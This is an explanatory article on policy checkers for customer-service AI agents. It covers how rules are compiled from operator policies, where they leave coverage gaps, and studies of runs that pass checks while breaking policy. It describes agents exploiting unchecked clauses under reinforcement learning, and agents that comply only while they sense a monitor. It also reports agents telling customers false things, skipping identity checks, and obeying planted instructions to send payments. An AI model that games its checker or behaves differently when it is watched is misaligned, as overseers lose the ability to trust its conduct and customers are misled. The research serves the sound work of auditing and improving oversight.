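# Agents That Exploit Gaps in Policy Checkers During Reinforcement Learning

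## Operator policies, policy checkers and training on their verdicts

An operator policy is the set of written rules that a company gives an AI agent that serves its customers. The rules cover matters such as when the agent may issue a refund, how it must verify who is asking, and what it may promise. The agent is a large language model that can call functions, known as tools, to look up or change the company's records while it talks to the customer. Usually the company puts the policy into the model's instructions as ordinary text and relies on the model to follow it. Some developers also encode parts of the policy in a policy checker, a program that reads the agent's actions and reports which of the encoded rules the agent broke.

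Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt at a task. A policy checker can supply one automatically, so the program used to monitor an agent can also be used to train it. But if the checker covers only part of the policy, training on its verdicts penalizes the agent for breaking some rules and not others. Coding agents trained on unit tests have learned to pass the tests without solving the task. Customer-service agents might similarly learn to satisfy the checker while breaking the rules it leaves out.

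### An airline desk and its scoring

Much of the research on such agents uses the benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). Its airline part simulates a booking desk with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, which is about two pages of separate requirements, called clauses. The agent may not modify basic economy flights. Before it changes a booking, it must list the details and obtain an explicit yes. It may offer a certificate as compensation for a cancelled flight only to certain customers, and only if they complain and ask for compensation. Six of the agent's thirteen tools make write calls (calls that change a record, such as a cancellation or a payment). A second language model plays the customer, using a script that the agent never sees.

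A run is one complete attempt at a task, including all its messages, tool calls and results. When the run ends, a program performs a final-state check, which compares the database with the one the correct write calls would have left. The program also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as a price. The run scores 1 if both tests succeed and 0 otherwise, and nobody has to read the conversation. Yao and colleagues could score runs this way because they wrote each script so that the policy and the customer's wishes together permit only one final database. An agent that cancels a ticket against the policy leaves the wrong records and fails.

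The score does not depend on how the agent reached the right records. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can break the policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, and still score 1. Barres and Dong (2025) presented a successor, *τ²-Bench*, whose airline tasks keep the same kind of score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) reuses those tasks and also has a language model grade each run for policy compliance, but this grade has zero weight in the result.

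The tools also do not enforce the whole policy. They reject some bad input, such as a payment method missing from the customer's profile, but the cancellation tool does not check whether the policy allows the cancellation. The policy text tells the agent to check this itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on the τ²-bench airline tasks. In 78% of the model's failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool returned an error message.

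Scores on the airline tasks have risen substantially since the benchmark appeared. The best model that Yao and colleagues tested, gpt-4o, solved 35.2% of them, while the top model on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard stood at 80.0% on November 20, 2026. The two figures come from different versions of the tasks, and the older version has serious flaws: Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 original tasks as having known faults, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions with the policy. A gap of a few points between two agents on the original tasks therefore means little, but larger gaps can still be informative. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, gpt-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so the model was making real use of the policy.

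### One program, three uses

A gate is a policy checker that runs before each tool call and blocks forbidden calls. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) generates gates from policy text. It turns the sentence about basic economy flights into a rule on the tool that changes flights. The rule looks up the reservation's cabin class and refuses the call if it is basic economy. The agent then receives an error that names the clause, and can try something else. On the τ²-bench airline tasks, with an open 26-billion-parameter model as the agent, the gate cut the share of write calls that broke an encoded clause from 66.3% to 2.6%.

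Those percentages come from the second use of a checker, as an audit, which judges runs afterwards and does not affect them. Yu and colleagues counted violations with 16 hand-written rules that were separate from the gate. The count depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If a single yes from the customer may cover a batch of write calls, the share without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. An audit can also apply rules that did not exist when the agent acted. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) had a language model condense 900 stored runs, 300 of them from τ-bench, into factual summaries. The same model then judged the summaries against policies it had not seen while writing them.

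In the third use, the checker's report becomes part of the reward, the score from which the agent learns. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, gives a simple formula:

r = u − λv

Here u is task success, 1 or 0, and v is the number of violations that the checker reports in the run. The positive number λ is the penalty for each reported violation. With λ = 0.5, a run that completes the task and triggers one report receives a reward of 0.5. Violations that the checker does not report are not counted in v. Yu cautions that such a reward exactly reflects the conditions in the code, which may not match the policy's intended meaning.

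Yu trained the model on preferences between runs instead of optimising r directly. The runs came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails and files is meant to redirect the agent. Yu sorted the runs by u and v and trained the model to prefer successful runs without violations to runs with violations. On tasks outside the training set, the share of runs with a reported violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%. Yu used the same checker for training and for this count, so the improvement concerns only the clauses it encodes.

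Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use a checker's verdicts in reinforcement learning. Their rule engine inspects every action, penalizing those that break a rule and crediting those that a rule requires. They keep these penalties and credits separate from the reward for task success, so the calculation differs somewhat from Yu's formula. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on small system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Agents trained on task success alone solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every run. With the penalties and credits, violations fell close to zero and success stayed high. Training on a checker's verdicts can evidently teach agents its rules, at least on tasks of this size.

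### Group-relative training

Reinforcement learning lets a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that what it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. (Researchers in the field also call the model's way of choosing actions its "policy", a sense unrelated to an operator's rules.) Whether a score counts as high depends on what one compares it with. Group-relative training, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems, compares a run with other runs by the same model at the same task. The model makes G attempts, and the advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

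A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

In an example group of four runs with λ = 0.5, one run completes the task with no reported violation and receives a reward of 1. Two complete it with one reported violation each and receive 0.5. The last fails, also with no reported violation, and receives 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training makes the agent's output in the first run more likely and its output in the failed run less likely, while the outputs in the two runs with reported violations are neither reinforced nor discouraged. If all four rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

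The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes its size but not its sign. In the basic version, every token of a run receives the same advantage, whichever part of the run earned or lost the reward. Because the estimate depends entirely on comparison with the other runs in the group, developers often sample many more runs per task than with older methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers to each question. Conversations with a simulated customer take far longer to generate, and their groups can be much smaller.

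Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, used groups of four. They trained open models on the τ-bench airline tasks and tested them on the τ²-bench airline tasks, which they treat as a separate set. Qwen3-30B-A3B (30.5 billion parameters) rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with a reward for the final database alone, and to 69.5% with added rewards for individual tool calls. A plainer form of the same training lowered the score to 54.0%. None of these rewards included a policy checker. In terms of the formula, the 68.0% model trained on r = u, and its score measures final databases.

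### Six clauses, four of them in the checker

In an invented example, an airline agent's prompt contains all six clauses of its policy, but the checker encodes only four.

| Clause | Where a violation shows | In the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: verify who the customer is before acting | Tool log | Yes |
| Basic economy: do not change basic economy tickets | Tool log | Yes |
| Confirmation: get the customer's yes before a write call | Tool log, including the customer's replies | Yes |
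| Refund: refund only to the original payment method | Tool log | Yes |
| Compensation: do not volunteer compensation | The agent's messages | No |
| Announcement: do not announce a booking before making it | The agent's messages | No |

Most of these clauses are simplified from τ-bench. Its airline policy has versions of the basic economy, confirmation, refund and compensation clauses. That policy also includes an instruction to obtain the customer's user ID, and the retail policy requires full authentication. Neither policy has a counterpart to the announcement clause.

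The distinction between tool calls and speech follows how real checkers work. Yu and colleagues built a gate that covers tool calls but not what the agent says. Nagarajan and colleagues did try to judge speech, but their summaries worked poorly for policies about message content.

Suppose a customer picks a flight, confirms the details and names a card on file. The agent replies that the seat is booked, and only then calls the booking tool. The database ends up correct, so u = 1. The checker finds nothing wrong in the tool log, so v = 0. But the agent told the customer something false, and if the call had failed, the customer might have left without a seat. Or suppose the agent offers a voucher that nobody asked for and the customer declines it. The agent makes no write call, so the offer doesn't appear in the records. Both are coverage gaps, ways of breaking the policy that the checker does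 not report. A run that passes the checker but breaks the policy is an accepted violation.

### What "free to break" could mean

An agent that trains on this reward might come to treat the compensation and announcement clauses as ones it can break without penalty. Alternatively, practice at keeping the other four clauses could make it more careful about all six. If it does come to treat the two clauses this way, that description could fit three quite different agents.

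The agent may be indifferent to the clause, meaning that the clause doesn't affect what it does. An indifferent agent volunteers compensation when the conversation happens to lead to it, and would do so equally often if the clause were missing from its prompt. One way to test this is to remove only that clause and check whether the agent's behavior changes. This is a narrower version of the test Yao and colleagues ran, in which they deleted the whole policy.

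Exploitation is a rise in accepted violations caused by training on the checker's reward. It can happen only if the violation tends to raise that reward. For example, saying "you're booked" early might keep an impatient simulated customer from ending the conversation before the agent has made the booking. Runs that contain the phrase would then succeed more often, and training would make it more common. Showing exploitation requires the violation rate from before training as well as after. The agents that Li and Shi trained on task success alone broke the rules in nearly every run, but their penalised agents also began training with almost no clean runs. The rules had probably never had much influence on these models, which is closer to indifference than exploitation. Showing exploitation also requires a comparison agent whose checker includes the clause, because any training at all may change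 how an agent talks.

To discriminate, an agent must be able to tell the checked clauses from the unchecked ones and act on the difference. Exploitation does not require this, because training can make early announcements common, as it can any useful phrase, without the agent representing anything about a checker. To find discrimination, an experimenter would have to vary the apparent coverage while keeping the announcement clause the same, for instance by telling the agent that a monitor now reads its messages, and see whether its conduct on that clause changes. An auditor who reads the messages will catch an agent that merely exploits a gap, because it will go on announcing bookings early. An agent that discriminates, however, may comply with the clause for as long as it can tell that somebody is checking.

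## How a policy checker comes to miss part of its policy

The checker in the airline example has two obvious gaps, because nobody encoded the clauses on compensation and announcements. Real checkers also have gaps that are harder to notice, such as a clause whose rule tests slightly the wrong thing, or covers five tools but misses a sixth. These errors can enter at any step between the policy document and the running program. They are easiest to trace in a system that translates the policy automatically.

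### From policy text to rules

NOMOS, the compiler that Yu and colleagues built, works in four passes. An ordinary program first splits the policy into clauses. A language model with 26 billion parameters then proposes rules for each clause by picking a condition, or predicate, such as "the cabin is basic economy" from a fixed list and naming the tools that the rule should guard. People write this list in advance, and it holds 34 predicates for three customer-service domains. If no predicate expresses a requirement, the requirement cannot become a rule, however capable the model is.

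The model's proposals vary between attempts, so it goes through the policy five times. The third pass, again an ordinary program, checks every candidate rule against the existing tools and their arguments. It repairs or rejects candidates that could never work, merges duplicates, and drops rules that only one or two of the five attempts produced. The last pass writes the remaining rules to a file, each with the sentence it came from, and the gate loads that file.

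One defect would have stopped every conversation at its first step. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues switched off all such checks, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could not function.

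| Candidate rules | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in five attempts | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as structurally defective | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few attempts agreed | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced by the gate | 10 | 5 |

Most of the drop from 79 to 10, and from 53 to 5, comes from merging. Five attempts at the same clause tend to yield the same rule several times, so neither ratio measures how much of the policy the final rules cover. The compiler rejected 30% of the airline candidates and 4% of the retail ones as structurally defective. Yu and colleagues' headline figures, 37% and 13%, also count candidates that the compiler repaired. A clause can still end up with a rule after one of its candidates is rejected, since a better candidate may survive.

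Other figures come closer to measuring coverage. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Yu and colleagues also compared the compiled rules with their hand-written ones on runs without a gate. The compiled rules catch 228 of the 234 airline calls that the hand-written rules refuse (97.4%) and 153 of the 190 retail calls (80.5%). But the hand-written rules encode only 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, and a clause missing from both sets doesn't affect the comparison. A judge model, this time given the full policy, reviewed 100 write calls that the hand-written rules had passed and flagged 14 under clauses that those rules don't encode. One involved a price that the agent had not recomputed. The judge made many factual errors elsewhere in the same audit, so these 14 are only possible violations.

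### Where the gaps come from

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies a similar compiler to an airline policy and distinguishes coverage from faithfulness. Coverage means that every relevant requirement has a rule, and faithfulness means that each rule is justified by the clause it came from. To test faithfulness, a language model describes what a rule does without seeing the original clause, and the system compares that description with the clause.

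The simplest gap is a clause that has no rule. On retail, Yu and colleagues' gate let through 582 write calls, of which 40 broke a clause in the hand-written set. Twenty-one of the 40 fell under two clauses that the compiler had never encoded, one on where a refund may go and one against exchanging an item for itself. Another 14 broke the confirmation clause, which had a rule that didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address. Some omissions are deliberate. The benchmark *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tests whether coding agents follow the written rules of software projects. It has checks for all 823 mandatory rules in its scope and none for the 166 that use "should", so an agent can ignore them all and still get a clean report.

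A rule may also test for less than its clause requires. Yu and colleagues wrote a policy for a simulated bank in AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. One clause forbids any change that the account holder's own messages don't ask for. But the rule's predicate counts a payment as requested if the account holder has named the recipient or if the recipient already appears in the account's history. In one task, the account holder had only asked a question, but the agent (Llama-3.3-70B) received planted instructions to send money. The gate let through four payments of $10,000 to payees from the history. The checks in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* can fail in a similar way. Each check first selects the code to which its rule applies and returns "inapplicable" if it selects nothing, so a selection that is too narrow hides violations.

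A check of the final database misses any violation that leaves no trace there. If a rule says that an agent must look up a reservation before cancelling it, an agent that cancels the right reservation without looking it up still passes, because the final database is correct. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate whose rules can refer to earlier events. It also replays runs in which five Qwen models, of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, had worked without the gate. At least 33 calls had broken a rule and changed the database, and 17 of these had broken a rule about earlier events.

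These rules all check what happened before an action, so they can miss duties that come after it. Suppose a clause requires the agent to tell the customer, following a cancellation, when the refund will arrive. At the moment of the cancellation the agent has not yet broken the clause, so a gate on the cancellation tool has no reason to block the call. A program that reads the complete log afterwards can check whether the agent told the customer. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a program that partly solves this problem for an in-car assistant. When the assistant turns on the air conditioning, its policy requires it to close every window that is open more than 20%. Before any call runs, the program works out the state that the proposed calls would produce and lists the calls still missing, such as closing the driver's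 window. This works because the duty is due immediately and its effect is easy to predict. The method wouldn't help with a promise to call a customer back the next day.

Rules also go out of date. If an airline adds a sentence to the agent's prompt requiring a manager's approval for refunds on some fares, the checker enforces the old policy until someone writes or compiles the matching rule. Bouchekir and colleagues store each compiled rule set under a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the policy text, so any edit triggers a new compilation. With a hand-written checker, someone has to notice the edit and update the rules.

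Finally, a clause may have two readings. The confirmation clause in τ²-bench, for example, leaves open whether one yes from the customer is enough when the agent announces two cancellations together. Yu and colleagues use the strict reading, which requires a fresh yes for every write call. The earlier airline figures of 66.3% and 36.8% differ only in which reading is applied. The choice makes a larger relative difference on retail, where the figures are 30.8% on the strict reading and 13.6% on the lenient one. If an operator means the strict reading and the checker implements the lenient one, the checker accepts a violation each time the agent makes another write call on the same yes. In the reverse case, the checker refuses calls that the operator allows.

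### Rules that refuse too much

In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the strict reading blocked a booking that the customer had confirmed. The booking tool rejected the agent's first call because of a formatting error, and the gate blocked the second because the first had used up the customer's confirmation. The agent apologised for a "system restriction" and passed the customer to a human.

To catch rules that refuse legitimate work, Yu and colleagues replay them over recorded runs of an agent without a gate. The program flags a pairing of a rule with a tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of the tool's calls in runs that passed. During development on a telecom policy, the compiler turned the clause "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time when an agent should send one.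 On replay, the rule refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs, or 95.9%. The same predicate also guarded the tool that resumes a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so the developers could remove the faulty pairing and keep the sound one.

This test misses subtler errors. The rule on basic economy tickets refuses every use of the tool that changes flights, but the policy lets these customers change cabin if their flights stay the same. Yu and colleagues reviewed a sample of refusals, and all 15 under this rule had blocked attempts to change only the cabin. Their hand-written checker contains the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. Agreement between two checkers is weak evidence when both may have misread the clause in the same way. Without the mistaken counts, the 66.3% violation rate would be 63.5%.

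The replay test also passes rules that never fire, because they refuse nothing in successful runs. Yu and colleagues met this problem in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, where they didn't run the replay test. One rule checked for an argument called "recipient", which several of the tools it guarded did not have. The rule never fired for those tools, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Giving those tools a rule that could fire stopped all the attacks, but the agent then completed 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%.

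Problems like these give developers good reason to loosen a checker, but loosening it can open gaps. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a gate that uses code to check facts in the tool records and a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about the conversation. Its developers dropped any question to which the model confidently answered "violation" on more than 10% of a tool's calls during development, which removed 17 questions for τ²-bench's airline tasks. They also switched off the airline check on hand-offs (transferring the customer to a human or giving up) because it had flagged 26% of the hand-offs in runs that otherwise succeeded. Both decisions probably made the gate more usable, but the 10% filter cannot distinguish a badly posed question from a good question about a clause that agents often break.

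### Clauses that resist checking

Some rules never get a check. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler that determines which rules get one. Its rules come from users' corrections to coding agents, such as an instruction to clean up temporary files before finishing. Operator policies are longer and more formal, but the same sorting works fairly well for them.

| Outcome | When the compiler chooses it | Does the agent get the rule? | Who checks it? |
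|---|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | The rule has no conditions or exceptions, and code can compute the answer | Yes | Code |
| Model-judged check | The rule needs interpretation | Yes | A language model |
| Guidance | The rule is clear, but no check passed validation | Yes | Nobody |
| Inactive | The meaning remains ambiguous | No | Nobody |

Code checks only required fields in a structured reply, explicit word limits, and comparisons of one field with a fixed value. Before activating any check, Zhou and colleagues have a language model write three to nine test cases. A separate reviewer model labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and the compiler discards or revises the check if the labels disagree. A rule that still has no valid check after three rounds becomes guidance if its meaning is clear.

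An ambiguous clause in an operator policy would usually become guidance too, because it stays in the agent's prompt whether or not a checker can use it. Even a clause that has a check may not be judged in every run. TellOnce returns "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, and does not count this as compliance. Anyone who turns such verdicts into a reward has to decide how to score "unknown". In the formula r = u − λv, an "unknown" verdict doesn't lower the reward unless the designer counts it in v.

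### What better compilers could fix

Language models have become much better at writing code, and many of these gaps will probably close as they improve further. Claude Opus 5 wrote the checks for all 823 mandatory rules in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. Chance also affects what a checker misses. Yu and colleagues compiled the same travel policy twice with the same model. One version let the agent create a calendar event requested in planted text, while the other contained a rule that would have blocked it.

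Even the announcement clause in the invented airline policy can be checked. A program by Bouchekir and colleagues extracts the actions a reply claims the assistant has performed and looks for matching tool calls. It rejects "I have closed all windows" if no call closes them. The program also accepts a claim when the call is in the same draft, so an agent that announced a booking and made it in one step would still pass. A stricter version could require the tool's result to come before the claim.

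But a compiler cannot list the requirements it has overlooked. Yu and colleagues found the gaps on refunds and same-item exchanges only after a judge model's verdicts differed from those of their hand-written checker, which also lacked the two rules. Adding the rules to that checker raised the measured violation rate under the gate on retail from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour in those runs had not changed. A stronger model does not remove the need for such audits. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model compile the airline policy, one of the 15 resulting rules required authentication, although the airline domain has no tool for it. The rule would have blocked all 14 airline tools if the gate had not discarded it on loading.

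Formal proof doesn't solve this problem either. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and proved that the gate admits a call only if the rules allow it. The proofs don't cover the writing of the rules, which a language model drafted and people corrected. In runs under the gate, a judge model flagged 182 calls, all of which the rules allowed. No rule applied to 69 of them. These 69 included 23 transfers to a human agent, which are plausible coverage gaps, and 23 calls flagged for the order in which the agent had handled the customer's requests, which the benchmark's policy doesn't regulate.

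Another 71 of the objections concerned consent. In these cases the gate held a recorded confirmation, but the judge read only the dialogue and found none. Sankar and colleagues' gate takes confirmations from a separate screen, where the customer approves one specific action. Runs without the gate contain no such records, so Sankar and colleagues could not count missing consent in them. An operator can close this kind of gap in the log by recording more, but not by improving the compiler. The records can also be wrong. In the experiment, a language model played the part of the confirmation screen and sometimes produced approvals that didn't match what the customer had agreed to.

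Some of the facts a policy depends on are hard to record. τ²-bench's airline policy lets an insured customer cancel if the insurance covers the reason. A checker can compare the reason the customer gives with the list of covered reasons, but it cannot verify from a chat log that a customer who claims to be ill really is.

Other clauses depend on a judgement that can't be settled by checking records. Bouchekir and colleagues point out that code can verify that the assistant asked the driver a question and got a yes, but not whether the request was unclear enough to need one. They rely on a language model to judge that, and its opinion can be wrong in either direction. Their assistant succeeded in 50% of single attempts at tasks with ambiguous requests, compared with 90% at tasks that test whether it admits that something is unavailable, where code can look up most of the relevant facts. There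 were only ten tasks of each kind, so the difference is at most suggestive.

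## Runs that pass the check and break the policy

Agents often break a policy and still pass the check, even when they are not known to have trained on that check. Several research groups have measured how often this happens by using other methods to re-judge runs that a benchmark scored as successes. In most of this work, the check was the benchmark's final-state check, not a policy checker. The reported share of successful runs that broke a policy ranges from under 10% to more than 80%, largely because the studies differ widely in what the second judgement covers.

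### Clauses that a program can test

Yu and colleagues made one of the narrowest counts by replaying their hand-written rules over runs without a gate. Their 26-billion-parameter agent attempted each of the 50 τ²-bench airline tasks five times. Of these 250 runs, 98 passed the final-state check, and 17 of those contained a write call that broke one of the 16 encoded clauses. On retail, with 11 encoded clauses, 52 of the 239 passing runs contained such a call. A second agent, Llama-3.3-70B, passed 57 airline runs and broke an encoded clause in 11 of them.

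Violations pass the final-state check when they leave the right records, for example when the agent makes a change that the customer wanted but had not confirmed. The count therefore depends on how one reads the confirmation clause. If one yes may cover several announced changes, the count drops from 17 to 9 for the airline runs and from 52 to 24 for the retail runs, while Llama's count stays at 11.

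Some of the 17 may not be violations, because the hand-written rules implement the basic economy clause incorrectly and count permitted cabin changes as violations. Yu found a similar problem on AgentDojo. The checker reported a violation in 71 of 570 successful runs by Qwen3-8B, but in 26 of those 71 it had flagged the action that the user requested.

### Right by luck

An agent can also make a permitted change without checking that the policy permits it. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and claims to have booked it that morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. An agent that cancels without opening the reservation is right only if the customer told the truth.

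Rabinovich and colleagues find such near misses using guard code that ToolGuard, an existing compiler, generates from the policy. The guard for the cancellation tool, for example, looks up the booking time. For each write call in a finished run, a program executes the guard and records every look-up it makes. The program then searches the part of the run before that call for the same look-up, or for another that returned the same fact. If it finds neither, the call is a near miss.

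Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of the airline tasks, with 200 runs each. Successful runs with a near miss made up between 8.4% (Qwen2.5-72B) and 17.3% (GPT-5-chat) of all runs with a write call. The share among successful runs alone is higher, because the runs with a write call include failed ones. The check that agents skipped most often was looking up a flight's status before moving a customer onto it. The researchers had added a dedicated tool for this look-up to the benchmark, but a flight search that returned the same information also counted.

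Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, apply the measure to individual write calls instead of whole runs. In their system, a second model, the guide, tracks the agent's progress through a graph of the policy's steps and gives it instructions for the next step. When GPT 5.4 ran without the guide, 25.4% of write calls on airline and 47.6% on retail lacked a look-up that the guard code required, counting only successful runs on tasks that required a change to the records. With the guide, the figures were 15.6% and 34.7%.

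On telecom, the measure gave 0% for every system, meaning it detected no procedural errors. But it only looks for missing look-ups, so it cannot test much of the telecom policy, which concerns questions the agent should ask the customer and steps that customers perform on their own phones. Two of the researchers therefore wrote a separate list of the steps each telecom task requires and their order. The plain agent passed the benchmark's check in 79 of 160 runs, but only 28 of those 79 met every condition on the list.

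### Judges that read the whole conversation

Finding false statements to customers usually requires a judge that can read the conversation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge, in a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 as agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, four times per task. The judge received the policy, the task's expected solution and the full transcript. It checked whether the agent had obeyed the policy, described it correctly, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A run that passed the benchmark's check but failed on any of these points counted as a "corrupt success".

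By this standard, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt in each domain. For Kimi-K2-Thinking the share was about 38% on airline and 56% on retail, and for Mistral-Large-3 it was 78% on airline and 76% on retail. The extra requirements changed the models' ranking. On retail, Mistral-Large-3 had an ordinary score of 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking had 61%, but when corrupt successes counted as failures, Mistral-Large-3 fell to 16% and Kimi-K2-Thinking to 27%.

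Many of the faults are false statements. In one airline run that received full marks, Kimi-K2-Thinking moved a customer to the right flight but said that it left at 5 pm, when the tool had given 11 pm. This violates the policy, which forbids the agent from providing information that came from neither the customer nor the tools, and it could leave the customer waiting at the airport for six hours. In the same run, the booking system rejected the certificate that the customer had chosen, and the agent switched to a gift card without asking. In another run that received full marks, Mistral-Large-3 offered a $100 certificate to a customer whose membership level did not qualify, much like the voucher in the invented airline example.

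GPT-5 was judging some of its own runs, which might have made it lenient. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs it had flagged, across the three models, and agreed with it on 124. This is good evidence that GPT-5 raised few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report an even higher share. Their tool, AgentPex, uses GPT-5 mini to extract rules from the agent's prompt and judge runs against them. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 58 runs with a perfect score (83%).

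Most of the violations in Claude's runs were minor. In 449 of 723 instances, Claude put text for the customer and a tool call in the same message, which the policy forbids but a customer would rarely notice. AgentPex also flagged more serious faults, such as the 11 times Claude did arithmetic in its reply instead of calling the required calculator. Seven times, o4-mini changed an account without verifying the customer's identity.

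Some of AgentPex's flags may not correspond to any policy clause, because it predicts which tool calls a task should require and flags departures from that plan. In one run, Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, and AgentPex flagged it for not looking up the reservations again afterwards. The extra look-up might be good practice, but the requirement came from the predicted plan.

### Why the counts differ

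| Study | Agent and tasks | What counted as a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 26-billion-parameter model, airline | A write call that broke one of 16 encoded clauses | 17 of 98 passing runs |
| Rabinovich and colleagues | Six models, airline | A missing look-up in a successful run | 8–17% of runs with a write call |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT 5.4, airline and retail | A missing look-up | 25.4% and 47.6% of write calls in passing runs |
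| Kang and colleagues | GPT 5.4, telecom | Any missed or misordered step | 51 of 79 passing runs |
| Cao and colleagues | Three models, airline and retail | Failure on any of six points | 27–78% of passing runs |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three domains | Any extracted rule or predicted step | 48 of 58 passing runs |

These counts usually include any run that breaks at least one rule, so a longer list of rules produces a higher share of runs with violations. AgentPex extracted 104 rules on output and workflow from the airline prompt. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of breaking each rule, about 65% of its runs would contain a violation. The same effect appears in the telecom results, where the plain agent satisfied 86.4% of the applicable conditions in its successful runs but satisfied all of them in only 35.4% of those runs.

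The studies agree better if one counts only breaches in what the agent did or decided, not misstatements. Among the flagged airline runs that Cao and colleagues read, 13 of GPT-5's, 14 of Kimi-K2-Thinking's and 23 of Mistral-Large-3's contained such a breach, or roughly 11%, 15% and 29% of each model's airline successes. For Yu and colleagues' first agent, the share is 9% or 17%, depending on how one reads the confirmation clause. The models and rules differ, so the similarity could be partly luck. Still, a tenth to a third of airline successes seems a more realistic estimate for substantive breaches than 83%.

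Errors by the judge also affect the counts. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge about 160 write calls against the clauses that their rules encode, and its verdicts differed from the rules' results on 77. In 30 of these cases, the records showed that the judge's verdict was wrong. For example, it counted four bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for the 24-hour cancellation window. Another 43 disagreements depended on how one reads a clause, and in 3 the rules had missed a violation.

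Programs make large errors too. One of the near-miss study's researchers annotated about 400 runs from two agents by hand and found near misses in 7% of each agent's runs. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced the annotations exactly. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of the other's, because it often missed look-ups that the agents had made. Reddy and colleagues audited their four hand-written airline gates and found that one was right in only 5% of the cases where it fired.

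When a policy clause is vague, there may be no correct count of the runs that break it. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 return requests built around unclear sentences in Amazon's return policy, such as the condition that an item be unused. Pairs of expert annotators rated the resulting conversations on five-point scales. Their ratings were identical only 23% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 72% of the time.

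### Mistakes, omissions, loopholes and exploits

Even a correct count lumps together runs that call for different remedies.

| Type | What happens | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent tries to follow a clause but gets a fact or the rule wrong | Signs of the attempt in the run, such as a look-up followed by a wrong conclusion |
| Lucky omission | The agent skips a required check, and the facts happen to permit the action | A missing look-up in the tool log |
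| Loophole | Each step fits the policy's wording, but the result seems to defeat a clause's purpose | The wording of the policy and the operator's intention |
| Trained exploit | Training on a checker's reward has made a violation more frequent | Violation rates before and after training, and in a comparison agent |

An operator might fix a mistake about dates by giving the agent a better tool, and a skipped look-up by adding a gate that requires it. A loophole needs a clearer policy. If the agent learned the exploit in training, the reward needs to change, or further training may bring the behaviour back.

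A single transcript cannot show whether an agent learned an exploit during training, because an agent that learned to skip a look-up leaves the same log as one that has always skipped it.

Honest mistakes can also be hard to recognise. In one of GPT-5's airline runs, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the account, and the tool returned "regular". But when the agent transferred the customer to a human, it wrote "Gold member" in its summary. It may have lost track of the record or given in to an insistent customer. The run passed because the agent had made the expected look-up and left the database unchanged.

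### Claude Opus 4.5 and the basic economy ticket

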